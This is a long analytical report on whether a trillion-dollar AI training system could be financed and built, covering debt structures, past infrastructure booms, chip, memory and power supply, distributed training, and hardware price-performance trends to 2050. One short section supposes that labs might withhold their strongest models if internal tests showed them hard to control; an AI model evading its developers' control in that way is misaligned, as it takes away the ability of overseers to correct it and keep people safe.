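The trillion-dollar system would be a small part of a much larger boom. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will invest $10.3 trillion in AI data centers from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of its gross domestic product (GDP) a year. That investment would complete 183 GW of capacity by 2032 and pay for part of another 118 GW. According to CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*, he compares this with 2.2% of GDP a year for the railroads of the late 1800s and a little over 1% each for the interstate highways and the telecom networks of the 1990s. The AI boom would also exceed the canal boom.

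On his figures, a trillion-dollar system built over three years would by itself cost about 0.9% of US GDP a year, almost as much as the entire telecom boom. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that AI companies would need about $3.7 trillion of revenue in 2032 to give investors in the whole buildout the return they expect. He says the many separate financing companies remind him of the subprime mortgage crisis. He does not predict a crisis, and thinks strong demand could still support the buildout.

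Earlier booms often ruined their investors but left useful infrastructure behind. Swedroe writes that several US states borrowed to dig canals in the 1830s and 1840s and could not service the debt, and that some defaulted. American railroads grew from about 30,000 miles of track in 1860 to 200,000 in 1900, financed mostly by bonds. Railroad building survived both the panic of 1873, which followed the failure of a bank tied to the Northern Pacific railroad, and the panic of 1893, when a large share of the country's track went into receivership.

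The telecom boom is the closest parallel, because suppliers helped finance it. In the late 1990s phone and internet companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable. Many believed that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months, when it was doubling about once a year. Equipment makers lent their customers the money to buy equipment, and Lucent alone committed about $8 billion. By 2001 most of the fiber was idle and the price of capacity had collapsed. Global Crossing, which had built an international network, went bankrupt in January 2002. WorldCom, which had more than $100 billion of assets, followed in July after admitting to accounting fraud. It was the largest bankruptcy in US history at the time. Lucent lost billions on customers who could not repay.

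The cables stayed in the ground, and new owners bought them cheaply. In 2003 Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for a majority of Global Crossing, which had owed its creditors about $12 billion. With little debt to repay, the new owners could charge low prices, and the spare capacity later carried broadband, streaming video and cloud computing.

A failed AI system would leave less behind than a failed fiber network. Fiber lasts for decades, and better equipment at each end lets the same cable carry more data. The buildings and power supply of a trillion-dollar AI system, worth about $320 billion, would also last, but they would be useful only to someone who needed that much electricity at that site. The chips would need a new user within a few years, before newer ones made them uncompetitive.

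### What a missed target would do

A hypothetical lab rents a trillion-dollar system for its full cost of $243 billion a year and expects revenue of $500 billion. Like Anthropic, it keeps 66% of its revenue after the costs of serving and selling its models. It spends another $60 billion on salaries and other research, and has $130 billion in reserves, about what OpenAI reported at the end of September.

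| Revenue | Left after serving and selling | After paying for the system | After salaries and other research | Reserves last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion, as planned | $330 billion | $87 billion | $27 billion | |
| $400 billion, 20% short | $264 billion | $21 billion | −$39 billion | over three years |
| $300 billion, 40% short | $198 billion | −$45 billion | −$105 billion | 15 months |

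OpenAI's shortfall in November was close to the 20% case, and the company has committed to spend about $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade.

The lab would first cancel whatever it could. Palladium reports that OpenAI and Oracle gave up nearly a gigawatt of planned expansion at Abilene when OpenAI's cash-flow forecasts changed in 2026, even though the financing was ready. Anthropic could also cancel its contract with SpaceXAI, which would then have to find another customer for the chips. Such cuts shift the loss from the lab to its suppliers, and they stop new construction long before anyone defaults.

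If that was not enough, the lab would try to sell shares, though the bad news would have lowered their price. A hyperscaler or chipmaker that depended on the lab might buy the shares or let the lab pay later, because it would lose more if the lab defaulted. The lab would stop paying its leases only if these efforts failed.

The guarantors would then have to pay investors or take over the leases. In the TPU deal, if Anthropic still owed the full $34.5 billion and the racks sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would have to pay another $15 billion to fully repay the A1 and A2 investors, and the B investors would lose everything. Broadcom could avoid the sale by taking over the lease, but it would then need a customer for more than a gigawatt of chips. Google and Nvidia would face the same choice at the sites they support.

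The value of the racks would depend on why the lab had failed. If its customers had moved to a competitor, that competitor would need more compute and might take over the lease, so the guarantors could lose little. If every lab had missed its targets, several guarantors would all be trying to sell or rent out similar chips, and prices would collapse. In Milmo's *‘We could hit a wall’*, Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, says he thinks this could happen if AI progress hit an unforeseen obstacle. He says such a stall could cause a financial crash, but he considers a stall unlikely.

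Lenders with a guarantee would get most of their money back as long as the guarantor stayed solvent. Those without one, such as the B investors and holders of CoreWeave's ordinary bonds, would take the first losses. Pension funds, insurers and banks hold much of this debt. Problems at one project can also affect another. Oracle had planned to use profits from its Wisconsin site to help repay debt on a site in Texas, but the Wisconsin site is now behind schedule.

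For AI development, the damage to new borrowing would probably matter more than the losses themselves. Lenders would charge more for every similar project or refuse to fund it, even if the lab involved had met its targets. The guarantors could support fewer new deals and would pay more to borrow. Broadcom already pays a higher premium over safe bonds than the other four large chipmakers that Reuters examined, and investors point to its backstop for Anthropic as a reason. Construction of the next, larger systems would stop or slow sharply for several years.

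The existing system would probably keep running, because switching it off would save the owner only the cost of electricity, staff and maintenance, which is about $37 billion a year for a trillion-dollar system. A new owner who bought it for $200 billion could profitably rent out its compute for far less than the first owner had to charge.

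## Could the chips, power and permission to build be had in time?

The chips, power and permission to build could probably be obtained by the early 2030s, though not by every lab that might want them. A trillion-dollar system would need roughly as much AI hardware as the world installs in a year at the 2026 pace. Chip factories are the slowest part of the supply chain to expand. Power is easier to get, because it has more suppliers and one training run can use sites in several regions. Local opposition can delay or move parts of such a system, but it would have to spread widely to stop it entirely.

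### Lead times

Epoch AI's argument that longer lead times will slow growth, the source of its 2035 date for a trillion-dollar fleet, starts from these estimates:

| What the lab needs | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million–$1 billion | half a year |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
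| More equipment in an existing chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The middle column shows what the lab spends on compute, not what the factory costs. A lab that wants $300 billion worth of compute may need more chips than existing factories can make, in which case someone has to build a new factory first. The lead time grows by 4–5 years between $30 million and $300 billion, or about a year for each tenfold increase in spending. Extending that trend to a trillion dollars adds another half year. On that trend, a company that committed the money today would have its system around the end of 2031.

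Epoch AI is not sure how much time each factor of ten adds. It uses a year in its main argument but eight months when it discusses the uncertainties. The best-known counterexample is Colossus, where xAI installed more than 100,000 H100s in 122 days, although projects of that size typically took one to two years. Developers can also apply for permits before they have the money. But Epoch AI may have missed some delays, such as the time it takes to train enough construction workers.

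Data centers have since gone up faster than the table implies. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but it now expects the site to hold 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, says in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, that Amazon has built data centers in as little as eight months.

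Chip factories have not sped up in the same way. Patel says the building alone takes two to three years. Most advanced AI chips come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new generation of chip technology, build the capacity and reach full production.

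The table's weakness is that it starts counting when one lab makes its decision, but TSMC doesn't wait for that. It has about 20 factories under construction around the world, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026), and a lab can order from them without waiting five years. So the chips available in 2030 depend mostly on how much demand TSMC foresees in 2026 and 2027. Wei is cautious about this, and said he believes what each customer tells him it needs, but not the total. TSMC also checks the progress of its customers' data centers to make sure its chips won't end up in storage.

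### The labs' share of the world's compute

OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than chip production because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that the two had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that together with xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta they had less than half. The rest went to cloud customers, smaller developers, recommendation systems and other uses.

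Epoch AI illustrates how long this can continue. Suppose that two labs have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple what they have every year, while the world's total triples. Their share after t years is

20% × (4/3)^t

Their share of the total doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% in just under five. About half a year later they would have all of it, and from then on they could grow only as fast as the total. The limit comes sooner if more labs are growing this fast. Five labs that began with a combined 45% would reach it in less than three years.

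A single training system faces a tighter limit, because no lab can put all its compute into one run. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI guessed that the largest company would have a third of the power capacity of US AI data centers and could use 80% of that for one run. On those assumptions, a 20–24 GW run requires 75–90 GW of AI data centers in the country. But using 80% would leave very little compute for customers. If the lab instead gave the run a quarter to a third of its compute, the share Nesov assumes for pretraining, the country would need roughly 180–290 GW. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the US to have completed 183 GW by 2032. A trillion-dollar system before then would probably need a lab that dominated the industry or was willing to turn customers away for months.

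### Chips

Chipmakers print many copies of a chip on a round slice of silicon called a wafer. Patel estimated how much manufacturing a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips requires. The table scales his figures to a trillion-dollar system. Its last row uses the ratio of power generation to computing equipment planned for OpenAI's Ohio campus.

| | For 1 GW | For 20–24 GW | Compared with supply in 2026 |
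|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers for the processors (3-nanometer) | 55,000 | 1.1–1.3 million | 6–8 months of TSMC's output |
| Memory wafers | 170,000 | 3.4–4.1 million | about a year's memory for AI chips |
| Lithography machines, each used for a year | 3.5 | 70–84 | a quarter to a third of those in use |
| Gas-fired generation | 1.25 GW | 25–30 GW | 5–6 months of large-turbine production |

TSMC has capacity for 160,000–175,000 3-nanometer wafers a month, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026). Phones and ordinary computers also use these wafers, and *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that just under 60% of them go to AI in 2026. At that share, one trillion-dollar system would take all of AI's wafers for 11–14 months.

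AI companies can't get many more of these wafers by outbidding phone makers. Chiam and his colleagues expect AI's share of them to reach 86% in 2027. Smartphones use about 437,000 of the wafers in 2026. If phone makers gave up a quarter of those, they would be enough for about 2 GW of additional AI chips by Patel's figures, less than a tenth of the system.

TSMC is adding capacity but still cannot meet demand. In July Wei said the gap between demand and supply was "so big", and Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026) reports that management still described demand as far above supply in October. TSMC has raised its planned 2026 capital spending from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. It is building 13 factories in Taiwan over the next several years and has added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*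 (2026) reports that the company expects its spending to keep rising. For the next two years the main obstacle is a lack of finished clean rooms, the dust-free halls that hold the equipment.

After that, Patel expects the limit to be extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print a chip's finest patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and each costs $300–400 million. A gigawatt of chips requires about two million wafer passes through these machines. One machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes almost 600,000 passes a year. Making a gigawatt of chips in a year therefore takes about three and a half machines. ASML can build about 70 machines in 2026 and, by Patel's estimate, only a little over 100 a year by 2030. Its suppliers make parts such as the mirrors in small numbers, with very specialized staff, and have been slow to believe in the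 demand.

This limit still leaves room for a trillion-dollar system. Patel expects about 700 machines to be in use by 2030, enough for 200 GW of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. The system would need 10–12% of that annual output. Sam Altman wants a gigawatt a week for OpenAI by then, enough to supply 24 GW in under six months. But several labs and cloud companies want similar amounts.

Patel's limit may also be too low. On a call in July, TSMC's finance chief said he saw no bottleneck in its expansion, because the company plans with its equipment suppliers well in advance. An analyst on the call said ASML had just announced more EUV capacity for 2028. But TSMC is planning for less than the labs say they want, so the labs could run short even if TSMC's suppliers meet its orders.

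Before processors reach the data center, they must be packaged, which joins them to their memory. In March, Chiam and his colleagues thought this bottleneck was easing. But in July, Wei said packaging was in such short supply that it limited his customers' growth, and he welcomed competition from Intel's version. Packaging is simpler than making the chips, and other companies can do some of it, so it is less likely to hold back a system planned for 2030.

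### Memory

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers stack next to the processor so data can move between them quickly. In 2026 each bit of it takes about three times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary memory, and the next generation will take nearly four times as much. By Chiam and colleagues' estimates, high-bandwidth memory makes up less than a tenth of the memory bits customers want in 2026 but uses about a quarter of the wafers.

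Patel says the world is adding 20–30 GW of AI computing equipment a year, so a 20–24 GW system would take most or all of a year's high-bandwidth memory. Supply will stay short because memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories, then had to build new ones from scratch when prices rose. Patel does not expect meaningful new factory space until late 2027 or 2028.

Falling sales of phones and computers help only a little, since a 10% drop in shipments would free about 3% of the world's memory. Ordinary memory has also become so expensive that manufacturers no longer earn more by switching to high-bandwidth memory, so AI companies will probably have to pay more for it. For a trillion-dollar system, the shortage mostly means higher prices, so the same money would buy fewer chips.

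### Power

A 24 GW system running around the clock would use electricity equal to about 5% of US generation in 2023. The Ohio campus will have at least 10 GW of generation for 8 GW of computing equipment. At that ratio, 20–24 GW of equipment would need 25–30 GW of generation. Adding 20% for spare capacity and assuming that turbines run at 90% of their rating would raise this to 33–40 GW.

The three companies that make the largest gas turbines can produce about 60 GW a year between them, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate cited in the interview with Patel. Utilities and other data centers want the same turbines, and Google is already paying deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. But Patel lists many substitutes, including converted aircraft engines, truck and ship engines, and fuel cells. These tend to be less efficient than large turbines, but a lab short of compute can accept that. Scaling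 the reported $33 billion for gas-fired generation in Ohio to 25–30 GW gives $80–100 billion, or 8–10% of the system's cost.

The United States added a net 250 GW of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2010, or 25 GW a year, according to Epoch AI's 2024 study. A trillion-dollar system would need about as much capacity as the country added in one of those years, but all of it would serve a single customer.

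Connecting to the grid takes longer than building a power plant. Epoch AI found that new transmission lines typically took about ten years and that new plants had recently waited an average of five years for a connection. Transformers, which change the voltage, could take two years to arrive. The wait has since grown. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* quotes LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman as saying that some buyers must now wait until 2029. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out* reports that the head of a cloud company said in the spring that customers had already claimed all the power available through 2026.

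Developers can avoid much of the wait by generating power on site, but they still need transformers and a gas pipeline. The chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility company, has named pipelines as a possible obstacle.

In 2024 Epoch AI expected power to limit training runs before chips did. Patel now expects chips to be the tighter limit by the end of the decade. He has the better argument, because a lab that can't get a turbine can buy a different kind of engine at a higher price, but it can't buy a substitute for TSMC's factories or ASML's machines.

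### Must it all be in one place?

A single site with 24 GW would be very hard to build. The largest power plant in the United States, the Grand Coulee Dam, has a capacity of 6.8 GW. The nearly 300 data centers of Northern Virginia, the country's biggest cluster, together had 5 GW in 2024, and Epoch AI expected them to reach about 10 GW by 2030. Epoch thought a single campus could have 1–5 GW by then, but a network of sites could supply one training run with 2–45 GW.

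Training can be split across sites because they need to share very little data. At each step of pretraining, the developer divides a batch of text among the sites, and each site calculates how its part would change the model's parameters. The sites then average these changes and update their copies of the model, exchanging roughly one number per parameter for every batch.

Epoch AI worked through an example with 16 trillion parameters and 8 bits for each number. The usual way of averaging sends every number twice, so each site transmits

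2 × 16 × 10¹² × 8 ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁴ bits

per batch. One of the best data center switches of 2024 carried 5.12 × 10¹³ bits a second and would need five seconds for this. Distance matters much less. Even if 11,000 kilometers of fiber linked data centers all over the country, the signals would need only 0.11 seconds.

The same method gives the bandwidth that a trillion-dollar system would need between sites. With 50 million H100-equivalents, the system could do about 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP in three months. At 20 fragments of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb, that is enough to train a model with 36 trillion parameters on 720 trillion fragments. Epoch AI assumes batches of 60 million fragments, the largest that GPT-4 is thought to have used. The run would then have 12 million batches of 0.65 seconds each. Signals would take 0.11 seconds of that to travel between sites, leaving 0.54 seconds to send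 5.8 × 10¹⁴ bits. Each link would have to carry about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bits a second, the capacity of about twenty of those switches.

Epoch AI expected links of 4–20 × 10¹⁵ bits a second to be possible by 2030, at a modest cost compared with that of the chips. The calculation above assumes that the chips keep working during the exchange. If they had to wait for it, they would be idle more than a quarter of the time at the low end of that range. Larger batches or sites closer together would reduce the loss.

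Google reportedly trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers, which is good evidence that a training run can be split between sites. Epoch AI could not tell how far apart the data centers were, so the example is only weak evidence that a run can be split across a continent. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because much of its compute goes into generating attempts at problems, which a distant site can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model.

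The 24 GW therefore doesn't have to be in one place. About ten sites the size of Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin would be enough, if one company controlled them all and they had compatible chips. Most of the labs' current sites are unsuitable because they mix several kinds of chips and also serve customers.

### Local opposition

If the system were split across ten sites, a county that refused a permit would also block only a tenth of it, rather than an entire 24 GW campus. But the developer would need ten sets of permits and would probably be refused some of them.

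Opposition has so far mostly caused delay and uncertainty. The Ohio campus still has no final agreement with its county, and residents near OpenAI's planned site in Georgia have gone to court. When Amazon wanted to take 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its data center in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to limit it to 300 megawatts, arguing that Amazon would avoid its share of the cost of the grid. Federal environmental reviews took an average of four and a half years in the 2010s, although Epoch AI expects them to be less of an obstacle under the present government.

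A delay of a year or two at some sites would push back the date when the whole system could run together. Meanwhile, the lab could use the finished sites for smaller training runs or to serve customers. Opposition would stop the system only if it led to bans in many states at once, or if lenders decided too many projects were at risk. Long transmission lines are more vulnerable to opposition than the data centers, because they need permission from many communities that gain little from them.

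### Government control of models

Governments can also restrict the models a training system produces. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that gives the US government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also agreed to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) covers all three cases.

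Measures like these change when a lab can earn money from its models, but they don't stop construction. A trillion-dollar system costs about $243 billion a year, so each month in which its newest model earns nothing costs up to $20 billion. The actual loss would be smaller, because the machines could keep serving older models or start training the next one. A lab that expects several hundred billion dollars of revenue can afford a month's delay. The risk that a government might withdraw a model without warning is worse, because lenders would have to allow for it before construction began.

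A legal limit on the size of training runs would have a much larger effect, because it would remove the main reason to build the system. A company might still want the same chips for its customers, but it would not need to link them into one system and could spread them over many ordinary data centers.

### Models that are too dangerous to release

The labs might also withhold their strongest models as unsafe if the models proved hard to control in internal tests. The effect on a trillion-dollar system would depend on what the labs did next.

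If the labs delayed their releases while they worked on the problem, construction would probably continue. Contracts for the sites are already in place, and both safety research and existing customers need compute. A delay of a few months would be much like one caused by a government review.

If a company kept its best models for internal use, its machines would run AI models that do research instead of serving customers, and the new models would bring in no sales directly. The owner of a trillion-dollar system needs revenue of roughly $370–670 billion a year, which older models would have to earn against competitors that might be less cautious. A hyperscaler with other income could keep this up for a while, but a lab that depends on borrowed money could not, because its lenders would refuse to fund the next system even if its staff were willing to build it.

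A lab that stopped training larger models would have no use for a larger training system, though it could still run customers' work on its existing machines. If only one lab stopped, the chips it would have used would be available to others, and one of them might build the trillion-dollar system. To prevent that, the leading labs would have to stop together, or a government would have to force them to.

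## How fast would compute grow if spending stopped rising?

If spending on the largest training systems stopped rising, their compute would grow about 1.4× a year, the rate at which hardware gets cheaper. It would double about every two years, compared with about every seven months in 2022–2026. If a company owns its chips, its total compute would grow faster than that for a few years, because new purchases would add to the chips it already had. The 1.4× rate is uncertain. Recent data fit rates from about 1.3× to 1.5×, and some of the past gains came from changes that chipmakers can make only once.

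### Another 2,000-fold increase by 2050

Nesov's series of training systems rises from 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2022 to 1.5 × 10²² in 2028, an increase of about 2,000-fold in six years. In *Slowdown After 2028* he calculated how long the next 2,000-fold increase would take if each new system cost the same as the one before, after inflation. Only price-performance would then grow, and at g times a year the increase would take

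ln(2000) / ln(g)

years. With g = 1.4 this is 7.60 / 0.336, or a little over 22 years, so the 2028 system's successor of the same relative size would arrive around 2050.

The result depends little on how large the last big system is. Nesov later lowered the forecast cost of the 2028 system from $140 billion to $60–100 billion. The increase since 2022 would then be about 1,000-fold, and repeating it would take 20 or 21 years.

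### How fast does hardware get cheaper?

The newest measurement comes from Epoch AI, which combined prices and sales of 24 AI chips. From 2023 to 2025, the average dollar bought 49% more computing performance each year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36–66%. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The three years of data therefore cover little more than one change of chip generation, which is a weak basis for a two-decade forecast.

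The 49% figure also depends on the fitted line. A direct comparison of the first quarter of 2023 with the last quarter of 2025 gives a 2.5-fold rise in performance per dollar, or 40% a year.

Even 1.40× a year may be too high for training. Chips can calculate with 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, and shorter numbers allow more operations per second but less precision. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise the result. But according to Nvidia's specifications, the GB300, which accounted for over half of spending in late 2025, is 50% faster than the older GB200 in 4-bit arithmetic and hardly any faster in 8-bit or 16-bit. Counting the GB300 at the GB200's speed lowers the growth from 1.40× to 1.31× a year.

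Longer records give similar rates. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as much computation, so performance per dollar grew roughly 1.5× a year. This comparison overstates the trend, because the P100 came just before Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* lists older estimates, including one that performance per dollar doubles every 2.3 years for ordinary processors and another that it doubles only every 4.4 years.

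| Yearly gain in price-performance | Basis | Years for another 2,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.17× | slowest of the older estimates | 48 |
| 1.31× | 2023–2025, without the GB300's 4-bit gain | 28 |
| 1.35× | ordinary processors | 25 |
| 1.4× | Nesov's assumption | 22–23 |
| 1.49× | Epoch AI's fitted trend for 2023–2025 | 19 |

These rates cover only chips, but buildings and power supply make up about a third of a system's cost. Their cost per calculation falls mainly because newer chips use less electricity for each calculation. Rahman reports in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the best chips have doubled their calculations per watt every two years. If that continues, and the buildings and power supply for each gigawatt keep costing the same, 1.4× a year is a reasonable rate for the whole system.

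### Where the gains came from

Over the long run, computing gets cheaper because chips hold more transistors. Moore's law is the observation that the number per chip doubles about every two years. A forum user called romeo estimates that the speed of AI chips for a given area of silicon has grown about 1.35× a year, with denser transistors contributing about 1.25× and better chip design 1.1×. Performance per dollar has grown at nearly the same rate, so a dollar must have bought roughly the same area of silicon each year.

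Transistor density has recently improved much more slowly than 1.25× a year. *The pace of progress 4 years later*, a retrospective on LessWrong, finds that the densest chips of late 2025 were only about 35% denser than Apple's M1 of 2020. That is about 6% a year, although the M1 was ahead of the trend. TSMC's next process, 2-nanometer, adds a little over 15%, along with either 15% more speed or 30% lower power use, according to SemiAnalysis. The small, fast memory built into processors is shrinking even less. In an industry roadmap, the date for the finest lines on chips to reach a half-pitch of 8 nanometers has slipped from 2028 to 2033. According to the retrospective, this delay may be because shrinking has reached a limit, or because chipmakers found easier ways to improve their products first.

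Packaging is one of those easier ways. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, joins two processors of about 800 square millimeters each, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print. The package lets them work as one chip, with 192 gigabytes of memory beside them. This let Nvidia double the silicon in each chip without waiting for denser transistors. Larger packages can save money on the equipment around them, but each extra processor still costs money to make.

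Shorter number formats have provided much of the rest. Epoch AI found that the raw speed of graphics chips rose only about 20% a year, and that tensor cores and shorter number formats added further gains. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, says that chip speed doubles about every year. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that this is nearly twice the real rate of progress, because the law compares 16-bit speeds of old chips with 4-bit speeds of new ones. Each halving, from 16 bits to 8 and from 8 to 4, is worth about two years of growth at 1.4× a year, but few bits remain to remove after that.

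### Memory and sellers' margins

Transistors account for a small part of the price of an AI chip. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that the two processors in a B200 cost $900 to make. Memory costs $2,900, packaging $1,100, and the parts lost when packaging fails another $1,000. Nvidia sells the chip for $30,000–40,000. Part of the gap between production cost and price covers research, software and networking, which Epoch AI leaves out of its estimate.

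Memory is the hardest part to make cheaper. Epoch AI finds that its share of component costs across the main AI chips rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. The density of this kind of memory doubles only about once a decade. Chip designers have not been able to use much less memory for a given speed either. The B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as the H100 and has 2.4 times as much memory. If everything in a B200 except the memory cost nothing to make, the production cost of a given amount of compute would fall by only a little more than half.

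Nvidia's margin is therefore the largest saving available, but it is a saving that buyers can make only once. Nesov estimated that avoidable margins make up at most 60% of the full cost of a system with Nvidia chips. Removing them would bring the 2050 date forward by less than three years:

ln(1 / 0.4) / ln(1.4) ≈ 2.7 years

He later put Nvidia's margin at only about a quarter of the cost of a data center, in which case removing it would save less than one year. A figure between his two estimates seems likelier. If Nvidia supplies $22 billion of a one-gigawatt data center that costs $50 billion, and keeps its overall margin of about 73%, its margin is about a third of the cost and removing it would save a little over a year.

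Some buyers have already made part of this saving. Google's TPU v6e gives 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as a GB300, based on what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Google already avoids Nvidia's margin and cannot make that saving again, so its compute would grow more slowly than that of a lab still switching from Nvidia to cheaper chips.

### The case for 2045

romeo starts from the supply of chips instead of the budget and gets faster growth than Nesov. Once investment slows, a single training run's share of the world's AI chips stops growing, which leaves only chip production and speed per area of silicon to drive growth. romeo guesses that production would then grow 1.3× a year and speed per area 1.2×, or about 1.55× combined. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years, until 2045.

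Nesov reached the same date by assuming that spending would rise slowly. The largest telecom projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the hyperscalers could each spend about $80 billion a year. He therefore assumed that the leading AI companies of 2050 would each spend three times as much per year as the $140 billion projects of the late 2020s cost, and that one training system would take two years' spending, or $840 billion. Spending would grow about 1.1× a year and price-performance 1.4×, so compute would grow about 1.55× a year. A training system costing nearly a trillion dollars would still be built on this path, but two decades late.

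The agreement is weak evidence about hardware, because both calculations reach 2045 by relaxing the assumption of constant spending. Producing 30% more silicon every year costs more money unless silicon gets much cheaper, and Nesov expects more complicated manufacturing to prevent that. If spending stayed constant, romeo's estimate of 1.2× for speed per area would give slower growth than Nesov's 1.4×, ignoring any savings on margins and manufacturing.

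Nesov also doubts that spending would rise smoothly. He expects a painful contraction in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower level. All of this assumes that no major advance in AI restarts investment. He considers such an advance possible but does not particularly expect it.

### Does cheaper hardware require rising spending?

Benjamin Todd, commenting on the same post, objected that the 1.4× might not hold if spending stopped rising. Each further improvement in chips takes more researchers and more expensive experiments. Chip companies fund this research from sales, so if sales level off, research budgets do too. Todd thought hardware gains might then fall to near zero.

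Constant research budgets would probably slow progress gradually instead. Suppose that research spending had to rise about 10% a year to keep hardware improving 1.4× a year, and that it then stayed level. The 10% is only an illustration. In a simple model where every gain makes the next one proportionally harder, the growth rate after t years, in logarithms, is

ln(1.4) / (1 + 0.1t)

After ten years, hardware would be improving 1.18× a year, half the original rate. A dollar would buy 10 times as much compute as at the start, compared with 29 times if the trend had continued. Another 2,000-fold increase in compute would take about 86 years instead of 22. If research spending had needed to rise only 5% a year, the increase would take about 42 years. Todd's objection therefore makes little difference in the first few years after spending levels off, but it greatly affects any forecast of 2050.

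Customers outside AI could keep paying for part of the chip research. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor production, according to Epoch AI, so phones and ordinary computers still supported most of it. The same companies used over 90% of the advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. A halt in AI spending would therefore hurt research on packaging and memory first. But transistor research is also coming to depend more on AI spending, since AI already takes more than half of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers and its share is rising.

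Nesov replied that chip research takes many years to produce results, so spending from 2022–2030 may still improve chips in the 2030s. He also saw no clear sign that AI spending had been a major cause of recent progress. He uses the 1.4× figure as a starting point because it is a long-run average that has held through several changes in how chipmakers achieved it, but he does not claim to know what would sustain it next.

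Spending also depends on hardware. In Hao and Merrill's model, a company with enough data spends more on training when chips get cheaper, so a hardware stall would remove one reason to increase spending. A long period of constant spending and steady 1.4× hardware growth is therefore a useful reference case, but that combination may not be stable.

### Are chips reaching their physical limits?

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that progress in graphics chips is running out for physical reasons. His main concern, according to The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), is the movement of data. Moving numbers between memory and the processor takes time and energy, and faster arithmetic does not help while the processor is waiting for them.

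The software company remio, in a summary of his argument, gives figures for two generations of Nvidia chips. From Ampere to Hopper, performance tripled while power use rose 1.7-fold, so performance per watt improved 1.8-fold. From Hopper to Blackwell, performance rose 2.5-fold and power use again rose 1.7-fold, so performance per watt improved 1.5-fold. The area of silicon also doubled in that step, so performance per unit of area improved only 1.25-fold. According to the summary, chipmakers also cannot use numbers shorter than 4 bits without preventing models from learning.

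These figures are better evidence that price-performance growth will slow than that it will end. A GB200 still gives 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price, even though much of the GB200's speed came from using more silicon. If the limits cut price-performance growth from 1.4× to 1.2× a year, the second 2,000-fold increase would take 42 years.

Dan Fu, who works on chip software at Together AI and teaches at the University of California, San Diego, replied that developers use current chips very inefficiently. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) reports his view that designing software and hardware together will bring the next tenfold gain. A tenfold gain would equal almost seven years of growth at 1.4× a year. But Nesov assumes that training runs already use 40% of chips' peak speed. If so, perfect efficiency on existing chips would give at most 2.5×, or under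 three years' growth, and the rest would have to come from new designs.

Chips could also keep getting cheaper after their performance reaches a limit. Manufacturers become more efficient with experience, equipment wears out more slowly than accountants assume, and a design that stays the same for ten years is easier to make at low cost. But the savings would mostly be on the processor, which is already a small part of the price.

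Completely different hardware could escape the limits. One reader of Dettmers's essay suggested memristors, components that store a number and calculate with it in the same place. But *The pace of progress 4 years later* notes that little has been heard recently of several new memory technologies that looked promising around 2021. It describes ordinary memory built in many layers as more promising, and this would bring faster gains than the present doubling per decade.

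### A fleet grows faster than a new system

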